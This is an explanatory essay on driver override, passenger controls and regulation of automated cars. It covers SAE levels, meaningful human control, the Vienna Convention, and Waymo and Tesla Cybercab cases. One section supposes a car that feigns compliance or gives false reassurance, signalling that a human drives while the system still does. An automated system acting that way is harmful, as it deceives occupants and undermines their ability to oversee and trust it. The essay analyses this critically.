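# Taking over from an automated car: driver override, passenger controls and false controls

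## Who is driving, and what the people inside can do

Some cars now steer, brake and monitor the road by themselves for part or all of a trip, with people inside who may be able to drive. Designers choose what those people can do while the car drives. Engineers, regulators and ethicists disagree about whether an occupant should be able to take over, how quickly the car should hand over control in an emergency, and whether its makers may let occupants believe they have more control than they do.

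Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. The person in the driver's seat looks up from a phone, sees a lorry stopped across the lane 80 metres ahead, and presses a button marked "manual". The car is covering about 28 metres a second and needs roughly 48 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road, so braking has to start within little more than a second to avoid hitting the lorry. The system may or may not have detected the lorry and be about to brake. The button might hand over control immediately, or only once the braking is done. It might do nothing and trigger a message saying so. Or it might light up the word "manual" while the system goes on driving. The car's designers decided in advance which of these would happen.

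### Who counts as the driver

What should happen when someone presses a control depends partly on who was driving beforehand. The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a person could reasonably drive). It divides the driving task into steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing where and when to go is not part of the task, so a rider who changes the destination on a phone is not driving.

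An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, as at levels 3 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A level 1 system steers or regulates speed, a level 2 system does both, and at either level a human remains the driver and must supervise. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for override.

| Level | Who drives while the system is engaged | Who acts when the system cannot go on | What the system does when the person asks to drive |
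|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, with assistance | The human, immediately | Disengages at once |
| 3 | The automated driving system | The human, after a takeover request | Disengages at once |
| 4 | The automated driving system | The system itself | May delay, if the car has driving controls at all |

A takeover request is the system's signal that a human must resume driving. SAE calls it a "request to intervene", and the term in UN rules is "transition demand". At level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must stay ready for this signal, after which the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person is also supposed to notice an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, without any signal. A level 3 system therefore gives up control as soon as its user asks, because the person must be able to step in even when the system isn't monitoring the part that has broken.

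At level 4, nobody inside has to supervise the system or be ready to take over. SAE International counts even the person in the driver's seat as a passenger while the system is engaged. The car may suggest that this person take the wheel when the motorway ends. If the person does not take over, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. It may stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane. At level 2, the driver has to bring the car to such a state, and at level 3 the user generally has to decide whether and how to do so.

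All of these roles are defined by a feature's design, whatever the people in the car actually do. In SAE's terms, a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the one who must answer the takeover request, and a level 2 driver who ignores the road is still the driver. Testing a car can't establish its level, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is meant to do. The SAE document also presents its roles as technical rather than legal. The party who was supposed to be driving, the party who actually was, and the party whom a court treats as the driver can therefore differ, as could easily happen in the lorry case.

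SAE International advises against using the word "control" without qualification because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. For example, a person who "does not have control" of the steering may still have the right to end the trip. The advice seems sound, and following it means asking what each control in the cabin does when someone uses it.

### What an occupant can turn, press or call

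The most familiar controls are the wheel and pedals. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can use them to override the system, which means replacing or changing what it is doing. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes how a test car on a Californian highway failed to detect a vehicle coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. The reviewer grabbed the wheel, and the car's steering did not resist. After taking over, the reviewer often had to wait 10 to 20 seconds before letting go of the wheel again.

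Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, bars robotaxi riders from the driver's seat and asks them not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake. A company spokesman told Axios (2026) that staff will contact any rider who does. According to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*, the driving controls are disabled while the system drives, and a car that detects interference with them stops the ride and alerts support. Motor1's *Man Climbs Into Waymo’s Driver’s Seat. Then He Gets A Call* relays a statement that nobody can override the system from that seat. If these accounts are right, a rider who grabs the wheel can make the car stop but cannot take control of it. Both are second-hand reports on motoring news sites, however, and Waymo's own rules tell riders only that the company monitors the controls.

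A manual-mode switch is any control a person uses to request that the system hand over driving to a human. The person may press a button, as in the lorry case, or push on the wheel or pedals, as in the Mercedes. A stop request tells the car to pull over or halt while leaving the driving to the system. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo explains that riders can choose a "pull over" option at any point in the trip. For vehicles with no provision for a driver, SAE International imagines an emergency lever that would make the system either reach a minimal risk condition or stop in its path.

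Passengers may also be able to call remote support, which in a Waymo starts from a button on the in-car screen, according to Waymo's *Contact Support*. What remote staff can do varies. SAE's taxonomy separates remote assistance, in which a human gives the system information or advice, from remote driving, in which a human brakes and steers from a distance in real time. For example, a remote assistant might look through the cameras and confirm that an object in the lane is an empty bag, and the system then drives over it. The assistant can talk to the passenger and perhaps help the car along, but does not drive it. If a collision with a lorry is one second from becoming unavoidable, the call is no use. Jalopnik's complaint that nearly all of a rider's tools are indirect was about harassment by people outside the car, but it applies with more force here.

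### Five ways a car can answer

A car can respond to a command from any control in five ways. The verbs below are shorthand for what designers have built, and don't imply that the car has a mind.

1. *Obey at once.* The system stops driving when the press arrives. In the lorry case the person then has about a second to find the brake.
2. *Obey late.* The system hands over after some condition holds, for instance once the emergency braking is finished or the person has a firm grip on the wheel.
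3. *Obey in part.* The system carries out a weaker or narrower version of the command. It might accept the person's braking but limit how far they can swerve, or answer a demand to drive by pulling over.
4. *Refuse openly.* The system keeps driving, and the display or a voice tells the occupant so.
5. *Pretend to obey.* The car signals that the human is now driving while the system still is. The name for this is feigned compliance.

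A conditional override is one that the system may delay, weaken or refuse under stated conditions. It covers the second, third and fourth answers, and SAE's allowance for delay at level 4 is one example. Stating the conditions matters because a driver who knows that the car will finish braking before it hands over can plan for the delay, while one who doesn't may spend the decisive second stamping on a pedal and wondering what has broken.

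What the car does and what it shows the occupant are separate choices, so the second answer (obeying late) and the fifth (feigning compliance) may differ only in the mode indicator. This is the display or sound that signals whether the human or the system is driving. Suppose the car waits two seconds after the press before handing over. If the indicator shows "automated" for those two seconds and then changes, the car has obeyed late. If it shows "manual" from the moment of the press, the car has feigned compliance for two seconds, while the person steers a car that does not respond. A car that ignores the press and shows nothing is harder to classify. The occupant may work out that it has refused, but only if they have time to notice that nothing happened.

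### When a sense of control is false

Felt control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens, whether or not they can. It becomes a false sense of control when the person believes a control would do something in their situation that it would not do. The definition mentions the situation because many controls work only some of the time. For example, a manual-mode switch that works in a car park but does nothing at motorway speed gives the occupant real control in the car park and a false sense of control on the motorway, unless they know about the limit. The definition mentions belief because a dead steering wheel misleads only riders who think they could use it as a last resort.

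Designers sometimes deliberately mislead occupants about how safe they are or how much control they have. A dummy control is presented as working but has no effect, or not the effect its user is led to expect. A "manual" button that only turns on its own lamp would be one. False reassurance means telling occupants that things are safer or more under control than the system's own data show. Feigned compliance combines the two, so that the control appears to work and an indicator falsely confirms that it has.

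Perhaps more often, nobody intends to deceive. InsideEVs reports that the wheel in a Waymo is there to satisfy vehicle law, and any comfort it gives a nervous rider is a by-product. A rule against touching the wheel does not show whether it works, because riders can be forbidden to touch working controls too. Labels can also mislead unintentionally. The STOP button in Tesla's two-seat Cybercab sends a request to pull over, which may take longer on a highway, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). A rider who has not read the guide may expect a more abrupt stop. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-pooling company, fits its test vehicles with a red button marked "SOS/Stop". MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* tells riders that pressing it connects them to the control centre, with help from the safety driver on board, but does not promise that the vehicle will stop.

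A poor mode indicator can mislead people about who is driving even when every control works. In the Mercedes that Engadget tested, an icon of two small hands turned from green to grey when the driver could let go. The reviewer struggled to see the change on the head-up display in morning sunlight, and the steering wheel hid the same icon on the instrument panel. The reviewer safely kept hold of the wheel until the signal was clear. Missing the change back would be dangerous, because the driver would go on trusting a system that had stopped steering.

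Advertising and product names can also mislead people about who is driving. *Tesla begins offering rides in a car without a steering wheel* (Ewing, 2026) points out that drivers who use the software Tesla sells as "Full Self Driving (Supervised)" have to be ready to intervene when it makes a mistake. "Full Self Driving" suggests that the person in the car is a passenger, but "Supervised" means that the car still needs a driver. SAE International avoids the term "self-driving" because people use it both for cars with no driver and for cars in which a system does any part of the driving. It would take surveys and experiments to find out how many owners the name misleads. An owner who is misled forgets that the car still depends on them, which is a different error from that of the rider who thinks the wheel has power it lacks.

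A control probably misleads occupants by design if explaining it to them would spoil its purpose. A clearer label on the MOIA button or a brighter indicator in the Mercedes would not undermine the design, but a dummy "manual" button stops serving its purpose once the user learns it is a dummy. This rough test does not settle cases where a company discovers that customers have misunderstood a name or a button and leaves the misunderstanding uncorrected because it is convenient.

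### What is on the road in late 2026

Most systems a private buyer can get are supervised driver assistance, where the car is supposed to obey the driver at once. Level 3 has lost ground since Mercedes-Benz won the first US approval for such a system in 2023. That system worked only up to about 40 mph, and the newest S-Class arrived in America without it, as Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports. The company now gives priority to a more capable level 2 system and expects level 4 in its production cars some time after 2030. It still plans a level 3 successor that should work at up to 130 km/h, but with no firm date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

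Most robotaxis have a steering wheel, but passengers may not use it. Waymo, by far the largest operator, had 4,000 vehicles in September, according to Ewing, and was running in 15 US cities by 3 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Few robotaxis so far have no wheel. Amazon's Zoox had about 100 vehicles when it began charging for rides in Las Vegas, as Mint's *Amazon’s toaster-shaped robotaxis are hitting the road* reports, and Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in September. Riders in both kinds of robotaxi cannot drive, but they can ask the car to stop or ask a person for help.

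### Where the views part

Some people would always let the human take over. Others would remove the driving controls, or let the car delay and filter the human's inputs, and a few are willing to consider calming passengers with false controls and misleading messages. They disagree on four questions.

- Do human takeovers help in an emergency? If the person with the phone needs longer than a second to start braking, an instant handover may cause the crash that the system was about to prevent. If the system never detected the lorry, a refusal removes the last chance of avoiding it.
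- Does felt control calm people, and does it have to be real? A passenger might relax because a button is within reach and never press it. Whether a dummy would serve as well is partly a matter for experiment, and whether anyone may install one is a matter for ethics.
- Who takes the blame when control was only nominal? The car's log may record that a human pressed "manual" a second before the impact, even though the press changed nothing about how the car moved.
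- What follows if a car reports obedience it has not given? The person in the driver's seat will steer and brake on the strength of a false display. Anyone who later learns that the display can be false has a reason to doubt it on the day when it is true.

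## The case for always letting a human take over

Someone who presses "manual" in a moving car may have noticed something the software missed. That is one reason to think the car should always obey. Two older reasons are that a driver has a legal duty to control the vehicle, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a machine they cannot direct. Supporters of this view can accept that people may be bad at emergency takeovers and still think a clumsy human with working controls is a better last resort than no human.

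### What the Vienna Convention requires

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a 1968 treaty that sets common traffic rules for the states that join it. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* lists 91 parties, including most of Europe but not the United States. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to "at all times be able to control his vehicle" (quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic*, 2013). The driver's duty also constrains the manufacturer, because no driver can control a car that does not respond to the steering wheel. The legal article *New Technologies and Old Treaties* sets out a strict reading under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so some automated vehicles have none.

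By 2013 carmakers and officials were discussing whether even driver assistance was compatible with the duty of control, and OICA, the carmakers' international association, proposed new wording. An amendment that took effect in 2016 settled the matter by treating such systems as compliant if they conform to UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, presents these as alternatives in *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*. The Dutch official treaty series, Tractatenblad (2016), also prints a matching change to Article 39, which treats equipment that meets the UN rules as meeting the Convention's own technical annex.

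The amendment does not require every system to have an override. A system that conforms to a UN regulation, such as Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, satisfies the Convention, although the regulation may contain its own override rules. The override matters most for a system that no UN regulation covers. Where no outside body has set standards for the machine, the driver must be able to overrule it, and this is probably the best support the treaty now offers for the "always" view.

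Article 34 bis, which the parties accepted in January 2022, goes further by covering cars that have no human driver. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) gives the text, under which a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with certain rules. The system must comply with the technical regulations of the country concerned, any applicable international instrument, and that country's legislation on how such vehicles may operate. The government presented the article to Parliament as a way for states to allow automated driving while still regulating its safety.

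The article applies only in the territory of the state whose rules the system meets. A car without a steering wheel could therefore be lawful in one country but, under the treaty, lack a driver once it crosses the border. Within a country that has passed the necessary laws, though, the Convention no longer rules out a car that nobody inside can drive. The legal tradition supports only the narrower claim that a human must have the means to drive if the law treats them as the driver, not that a human must always be able to take over.

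### Control without hands on the wheel

The philosophical argument comes from a debate about weapons. Campaigners and diplomats worried that armies would deploy machines that choose their own targets, and that nobody would be responsible for the deaths. They demanded "meaningful human control", often without explaining what would make control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it and extended the idea to self-driving cars. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of how people decide and act, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

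To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. This means that if the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. An image classifier that seems to distinguish wolves from huskies but has actually learned to detect snow fails this test, because it would misclassify a husky in the snow.

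*Tracing.* At least one person who designs, operates or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition fails if that knowledge and sense of responsibility belong to different people. For instance, the programmers may know the system's limits but assume that the users will be held responsible, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate what the system can do.

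The person in the car can have reasons to take over that no programmer listed. A child in the back may be choking, or a police officer may be waving traffic onto the verge. An override lets the system respond to such reasons without having to recognise them. This seems at first to support a steering wheel that always works, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being "in the loop" is enough for control, since a person may be able to intervene and still lack the information, time or capacity to do it well.

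In 2016, a Tesla Model S was steering itself under Autopilot, a level 2 system, when a lorry crossed its path. The sensors did not recognise the lorry, the driver did not brake, and he died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) point out in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that the controls worked. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time. If a working wheel and brake were enough for meaningful control, he would have had it until the moment of impact.

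Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that he did not. They sort a driver's reasons by how closely each relates to the car's movements. An intention to brake now is "proximal", and a plan to get home alive is "distal". The Tesla responded to his proximal intentions, including his intention to let the system drive. It could not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was not going to intervene. Tracing was also doubtful. The company had warned him to keep his hands on the wheel, but it had also sold the feature as "Autopilot", and he may have overrated both the car and his own ability to supervise it.

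Suppose instead that the car had noticed that the driver was not responding to its warnings, slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. It would have served his plan to get home alive, even though he touched nothing. If the people who designed the car also understood its limits and accepted responsibility for it, the tracing condition would also be met. So meaningful human control does not always require a working wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

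They also sketch a rule under which a car would act on the driver's most immediate intention unless it conflicts with a more distal reason, which may be the driver's own or society's. In their example, John comes upon a crash late at night and wants to drive past. His car disconnects the wheel and the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the law requires him to. This is human control in their sense because the car is carrying out what legislators decided, even though John is not the one in control. They add that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow, and that a different rule could give the driver's wishes priority.

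Philosophers have not settled whose reasons count. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system has to track normative reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an act. A hard pull on the wheel shows what the driver wants, but if that argument is right, the car (or its designers) would still have to determine whether there is good reason to do it. The theory of meaningful human control would then give little support to a right to take over.

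The theory does support a more modest requirement than always letting a human take over. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that pilots are supposed to trust in a split-second emergency but can override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers have a duty to make this check possible. Applied to cars, this means that the override may have conditions, but anyone whom the manufacturer or the law expects to take over must be able to find out in advance what those conditions are and what the controls will do.

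### Failures nobody planned for

The practical argument avoids most of these difficulties. Software fails in situations that its makers did not foresee, and they also have to write any list of conditions for refusing an override in advance, so the list can fail in the same way. Letting the system judge an override is also circular, because the system may be what has failed. When Engadget's reviewer grabbed the wheel of the Mercedes, a filter that first checked whether the input was necessary would probably have relied on the car's own picture of the road, which did not include the approaching vehicle.

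Some drivers already use the override in this way. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who were testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They found 26 instances in which people linked the car's braking to feeling safe, and in seven of these the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Two of the drivers said they felt safe because they could quickly take over. One kept a foot almost always on the accelerator, ready to cancel sudden braking. The interviews record how safe people felt, which may differ from how safe they were, and the researchers recruited the volunteers through social media. The interviews do show that the practical argument depends on a person who is watching the road and ready to act.

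### Moving a car that has stopped

An automated car can also fail by stopping and staying where it is. Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on the streets of Austin on 3 September 2026 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The next day, federal regulators opened an investigation into how Tesla had certified the car (Condon, 2026).

*Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on 11 September that Texas firefighters were calling for federal regulators to require steering wheels in self-driving cars. The report is based on an NBC interview with one Austin Fire Department officer, Matthew McElearney. He objected that crews have to use a touchscreen to move a Cybercab. A firefighter may be wearing gloves or be covered in sweat and dust, the car may be damaged or without power, and a slip of the finger could send it the wrong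 way.

If the screen does not work, crews have to call Tesla. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* describes the procedure in the company's guide for responders, which is more than 70 pages long. Responders must be in uniform and ready to show identification to a camera on the door pillar before a person will help them. *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) reports that Austin's first responders have completed training on the car, but McElearney told NBC that he was unsure how well the training would work in the field. By mid-September, Jalopnik had found no reports of a Cybercab obstructing an emergency, so the objection is about what could happen with this car.

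Jalopnik reports that Austin's crews had already dealt with other driverless cars that were parked or disabled, but gives no dates or numbers. It also cites a July 2026 letter in which the head of NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, urged companies to stop hindering responders. This evidence supports the claim that driverless cars get stuck in awkward places, but it doesn't show how often they delay an ambulance or a fire engine.

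### A crew at a standstill and a passenger at speed

McElearney's reasons are good ones for giving crews a control that works on a stationary car, but they hardly apply to a passenger on a motorway. Crews are trained and can look around the car before moving it, while a passenger may be drunk, unlicensed or a child. During a wrong input lasting one second, a car travels about a metre and a half at walking pace and 28 metres at 100 km/h.

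An emergency crew needs some way to release the brakes and steer the car without its main power supply, though not necessarily a steering wheel. A wheel would solve the problem of gloves and sweat, but if it were connected to the tyres only electronically, a dead battery would disable it along with the screen. Many lifts have a key switch that gives firefighters control without giving it to everyone else, and a car could have something similar. The designer would have to weigh theft against delay, since a check that keeps strangers from driving off also slows the crew down.

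The strongest reason to let a passenger take over at speed is that the car may fail in a way nobody foresaw, such as not detecting a lorry. A brake would help, or a stop control that does not depend on the failed software. A steering wheel would also let the passenger swerve into another lane. Even a brake carries a risk, because a frightened passenger could stop the car in fast traffic for no reason. The takeover experiments bear on how often people's interventions help.

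The case is strongest for a person who is supposed to be supervising the car. A level 2 driver has the legal duty to supervise and will have to answer for a crash, but could not carry out that duty without the controls. A level 3 user also needs working controls to respond to a takeover request.

A privately owned level 4 car with a steering wheel is a harder case. Its owner can drive, but may have been watching the road for ten minutes or may have woken up just before pressing the button. The reasons for immediate takeover apply well to an owner who has been watching but badly to one who has just woken, and a car that always obeys at once would hand control to either of them without delay.

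## The case for removing the driving controls

The owner who wakes up in a level 4 car and presses "manual" is dangerous only because the car has driving controls to hand over. Removing the wheel and pedals also prevents anyone from grabbing them in a panic or half asleep. The argument for removing them is that people who no longer drive stop paying attention and, over months or years, lose skill. They probably can't help by taking the wheel, and a drunk passenger or a child could take it too. Once the software makes few enough mistakes, human input causes more crashes than it prevents, and the car is safer without the wheel.

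The last step of the argument is partly a comparison of the crashes occupants prevent with the crashes they cause. Suppose that in every million miles the system gets into *f* situations that will end in a crash unless someone steps in, and occupants prevent a fraction *r* of those crashes. Over the same distance, occupants intervene needlessly *g* times and cause a crash in a fraction *c* of those cases. If all the crashes are equally bad, a steering wheel is worth having only if *f* × *r* is greater than *g* × *c*.

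In an example with invented numbers, a car meets two dangerous situations and the rescue rate, *r*, is one in four, so the wheel prevents half a crash on average. Passengers also grab the wheel needlessly five times, and one in twenty of those grabs causes a crash, so the wheel causes a quarter of a crash on average. It prevents more crashes than it causes and should stay. If better software cuts the dangerous situations to a tenth of that number, the wheel prevents only a twentieth of a crash but still causes a quarter, so it should go. Better software may also lower *r*, because people watch less carefully when nothing ever goes wrong, and it doesn't make passengers any less likely to be drunk.

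### Losing attention and skill

The classic account of the first step is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

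People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cited earlier vigilance research which found that even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Taking over is also difficult, because someone who has been controlling a process by hand knows what it is doing and what it will do next, while someone called in from the side needs time to work this out. For example, a person who looks up from a phone and takes the wheel may swerve into a motorcycle coming up behind on the left that someone who had been driving for ten minutes would know about.

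Skills also fade without use, and the machine hands over when something unusual has happened, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. This part of the argument applies to cars only after people have gone some time without driving. A robotaxi passenger who drove to work yesterday can still drive, and lacks only awareness of what is happening on the road.

Bainbridge discussed better alarms, simulator practice, and letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, and did not conclude that designers should remove the human. Some systems leave designers little choice but to keep one, since an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot just stop. But a car usually can stop, and if it can reach a minimal risk condition without help, as a level 4 car is supposed to, nobody has to stand by to take over, and there is less reason to keep the driving controls.

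### Google's commuters

Google reached a similar view by lending automated Lexus cars to its own staff in 2012. According to the October 2015 monthly report on its self-driving project, employees from outside the project volunteered to use the cars for the motorway part of their commute. They promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them. They enjoyed the ride and found the commute less tiring, but they did not keep paying attention. One man turned round to search the back seat for a phone charger while the car was doing 65 mph.

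John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told Reuters in 2017 that other test users had napped or put on makeup. He said that people who had lost track of their surroundings found it hard to take over, and that the company had stopped developing features that required them to. In 2014 the project showed a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. Occupants had one button to start the trip and another to stop it.

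The company was observing its own employees, without a control group, and a few vivid clips are weak evidence of how often people looked away. Still, the observations make it hard to believe that instructions and a signature will keep a commuter watching the road.

However, the tests support Google's decision to stop relying on the occupant to rescue the car much better than its decision to remove the wheel. The first follows fairly directly from what the cameras recorded. The second also assumes that unneeded interventions would do more harm than the occasional useful one would do good, and the commuters' inattention doesn't establish that. The company later had to fit the prototype with temporary controls for tests on California's public roads, and in 2017 it retired the prototype in favour of minivans with ordinary steering wheels. Waymo's cars today still have a wheel but do not depend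 on anyone to use it.

If riders cannot use the steering wheel, removing it does little more to prevent harmful input, but it also ensures that no rider counts on the wheel as a last resort.

### Drunk robots

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard (2017) go much further in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They agree that systems which need an ordinary person's supervision are likely to be dangerous, and then consider cars that need none. They argue that selling such cars is wrong as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, they argue, human driving becomes hard to justify and the law should forbid it.

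The title compares human drivers to drunk robots. We would not allow a robot on the road if it drove like a drunk and a sober one was available. If machines become much safer than people, a human who insists on driving is like the drunk robot, imposing extra danger on others for convenience or pleasure. It is no defence that people may take risks with their own lives, because a cyclist whom the driver hits did not agree to the risk.

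One objection to this argument is that societies already let people impose some avoidable risk on others, for instance by driving an old car with poor brakes when they could afford a new one. Whether the extra risk of human driving is acceptable depends on how large it is and how much people value driving, and knowing that an automated car is safer than a human isn't enough to determine either. Careful drivers may also object to being judged by an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

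For cabin design, the more important gap is that Sparrow and Howard compare only a human who drives all the time with a machine that drives all the time. With an emergency override, the machine drives and a person very occasionally interrupts. Even if humans drive far worse than machines, this combination could be better than either alone, provided the person interrupts mostly when the machine is about to fail. A ban on manual driving is therefore compatible with keeping a brake pedal for emergencies.

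### Are the machines safer?

Everything so far assumes that the car drives better than a person. The best-known peer-reviewed test of this is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of January 2025.

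The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and compared its crash rates with those of human drivers for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. They counted crashes with a reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's rate was lower on all three, by more than chance would explain. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

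Differences this large are hard to explain away, although the study has limits. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage. The human figures rest mainly on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, and the size of the correction needed is uncertain. The sample is also too small to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because the United States has somewhat more than one road death per 100 million miles, and fewer than one would be expected over the distance studied. Most of the driving was on city streets, not on a motorway like the one where the lorry is standing.

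The result supports the claim that a car no occupant can drive can be much safer than one driven by an ordinary person. The study cannot show whether a working brake pedal would make the same car even safer, because nobody rode in a version with one for comparison.

Waymo's record also doesn't show that another company's software is safe. In June 2026, two US senators wrote to NHTSA complaining that Tesla's claims for its driver assistance compared new Teslas with the whole American fleet and relied on incomplete crash data (Senator Markey's office, 2026). There is very little public data on the Cybercab. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), drawing on data that NHTSA published on 16 November, counts eight crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin at under 5 mph and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a human supervisor,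 one of them travelling at 53 mph in Philadelphia. Without the mileage for each group, we can't calculate crash rates or conclude that the wheel made the test cars less safe.

### Two ways onto American roads

Federal safety standards, most of them written for human drivers, assume that a car has manual controls. In most countries a regulator must approve a new model before it goes on sale, but The Standard (2026) explains that American carmakers certify their own vehicles. A company that wants to leave out the brake pedal can ask for an exemption or certify that its car complies without one. Zoox ended up with an exemption, and Tesla has tried certifying compliance itself.

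Zoox had also started by certifying its own vehicle. NHTSA began reviewing that certification in 2022 and closed the review in 2025, when it gave the company a temporary exemption, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026). Ewing reports that in July 2026 regulators allowed Zoox to use up to 2,500 of its vans, which have no driver's seat, on US roads.

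Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026 without an exemption. NHTSA opened a federal investigation, audit AQ26002, the same day and announced it a day later. According to the agency's file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the cars met "all applicable" federal standards. NHTSA wants to know how far that certification relied on Tesla deciding that certain standards do not apply to a car without a driver. The file estimates the number of cars at 1,000, which some news reports mistook for the number on the streets. Tesla had listed 45 in Texas, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). Texas relies on companies to attest that their vehicles meet the rules and did not approve the Cybercab separately.

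A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, considers the most awkward to be the one about Standard 135, which requires a foot control for the brakes. The Cybercab has none. The agency also asked about mirrors and about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, because other rules forbid manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

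The answers were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It met that deadline but marked its entire response as confidential business information, so the public can't yet read its argument. NHTSA's chief counsel can refuse confidential treatment or demand a public version, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relays a report by Electrek. The agency had not found that the car breaks any standard.

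The rules may change before the dispute ends. NHTSA has begun work on eight sets of changes, including to the standards on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, and insists that the existing standards apply until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla and the Trump administration both want these barriers gone and may disagree mainly about timing. If so, the legal dispute is a poor guide to safety, because a car can break a rule about foot brakes and still be safe, and a regulator can delete that rule without learning whether passengers are better off.

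The number of people riding in these cars is growing. The Cybercab service had reached Dallas by 19 November, according to Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. By then, Tesla was also inviting some people to order a Cybercab for personal use at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026), although Ewing had thought in September that private citizens would find it difficult or impossible to run one legally. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in November that he also planned a version of the larger Model Y with no wheel or pedals. Removing the controls matters more when people own the car, because a robotaxi passenger can order another if theirs stops working, while an owner is left with a car they cannot move themselves if the software won't drive it.

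### A joystick for someone else

The Cybercab can be driven by hand, but not by its passengers. On 7 and 8 September, two riders posted videos of a virtual joystick on the car's touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) describes a grey box that a user would apparently swipe up and down to move the car and sideways to steer, with buttons to stop and sound the horn. Neither rider could move the car with it. The camera images suggested the screen had stayed in a mode meant for manoeuvring at a charging station.

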